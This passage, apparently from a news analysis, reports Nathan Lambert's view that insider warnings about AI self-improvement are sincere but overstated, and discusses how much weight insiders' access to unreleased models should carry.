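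Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the warnings are sincere but mistaken. He describes some coordination. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and Lambert suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to spread the word. He doubts that anyone foresaw how widely the post would spread. He mainly objects that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement of what comes next. He expects self-improvement to bring much smaller gains than they do, because people and organisations will still slow the work down and models will remain poor at some kinds of reasoning. He credits Hubinger with at least naming a clear outcome, and thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing.

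Lambert's explanation fits the evidence better than the charge of marketing does, but it doesn't settle who is right about self-improvement. Axios argues that insiders deserve a hearing because they have seen models the public hasn't. In August that advantage looked small at Anthropic, where Model 2 was only slightly ahead of Mythos 5, but Mills's sources later described a much wider gap. A wider gap gives an insider's estimate more weight but also makes it harder for anyone outside the companies to check.
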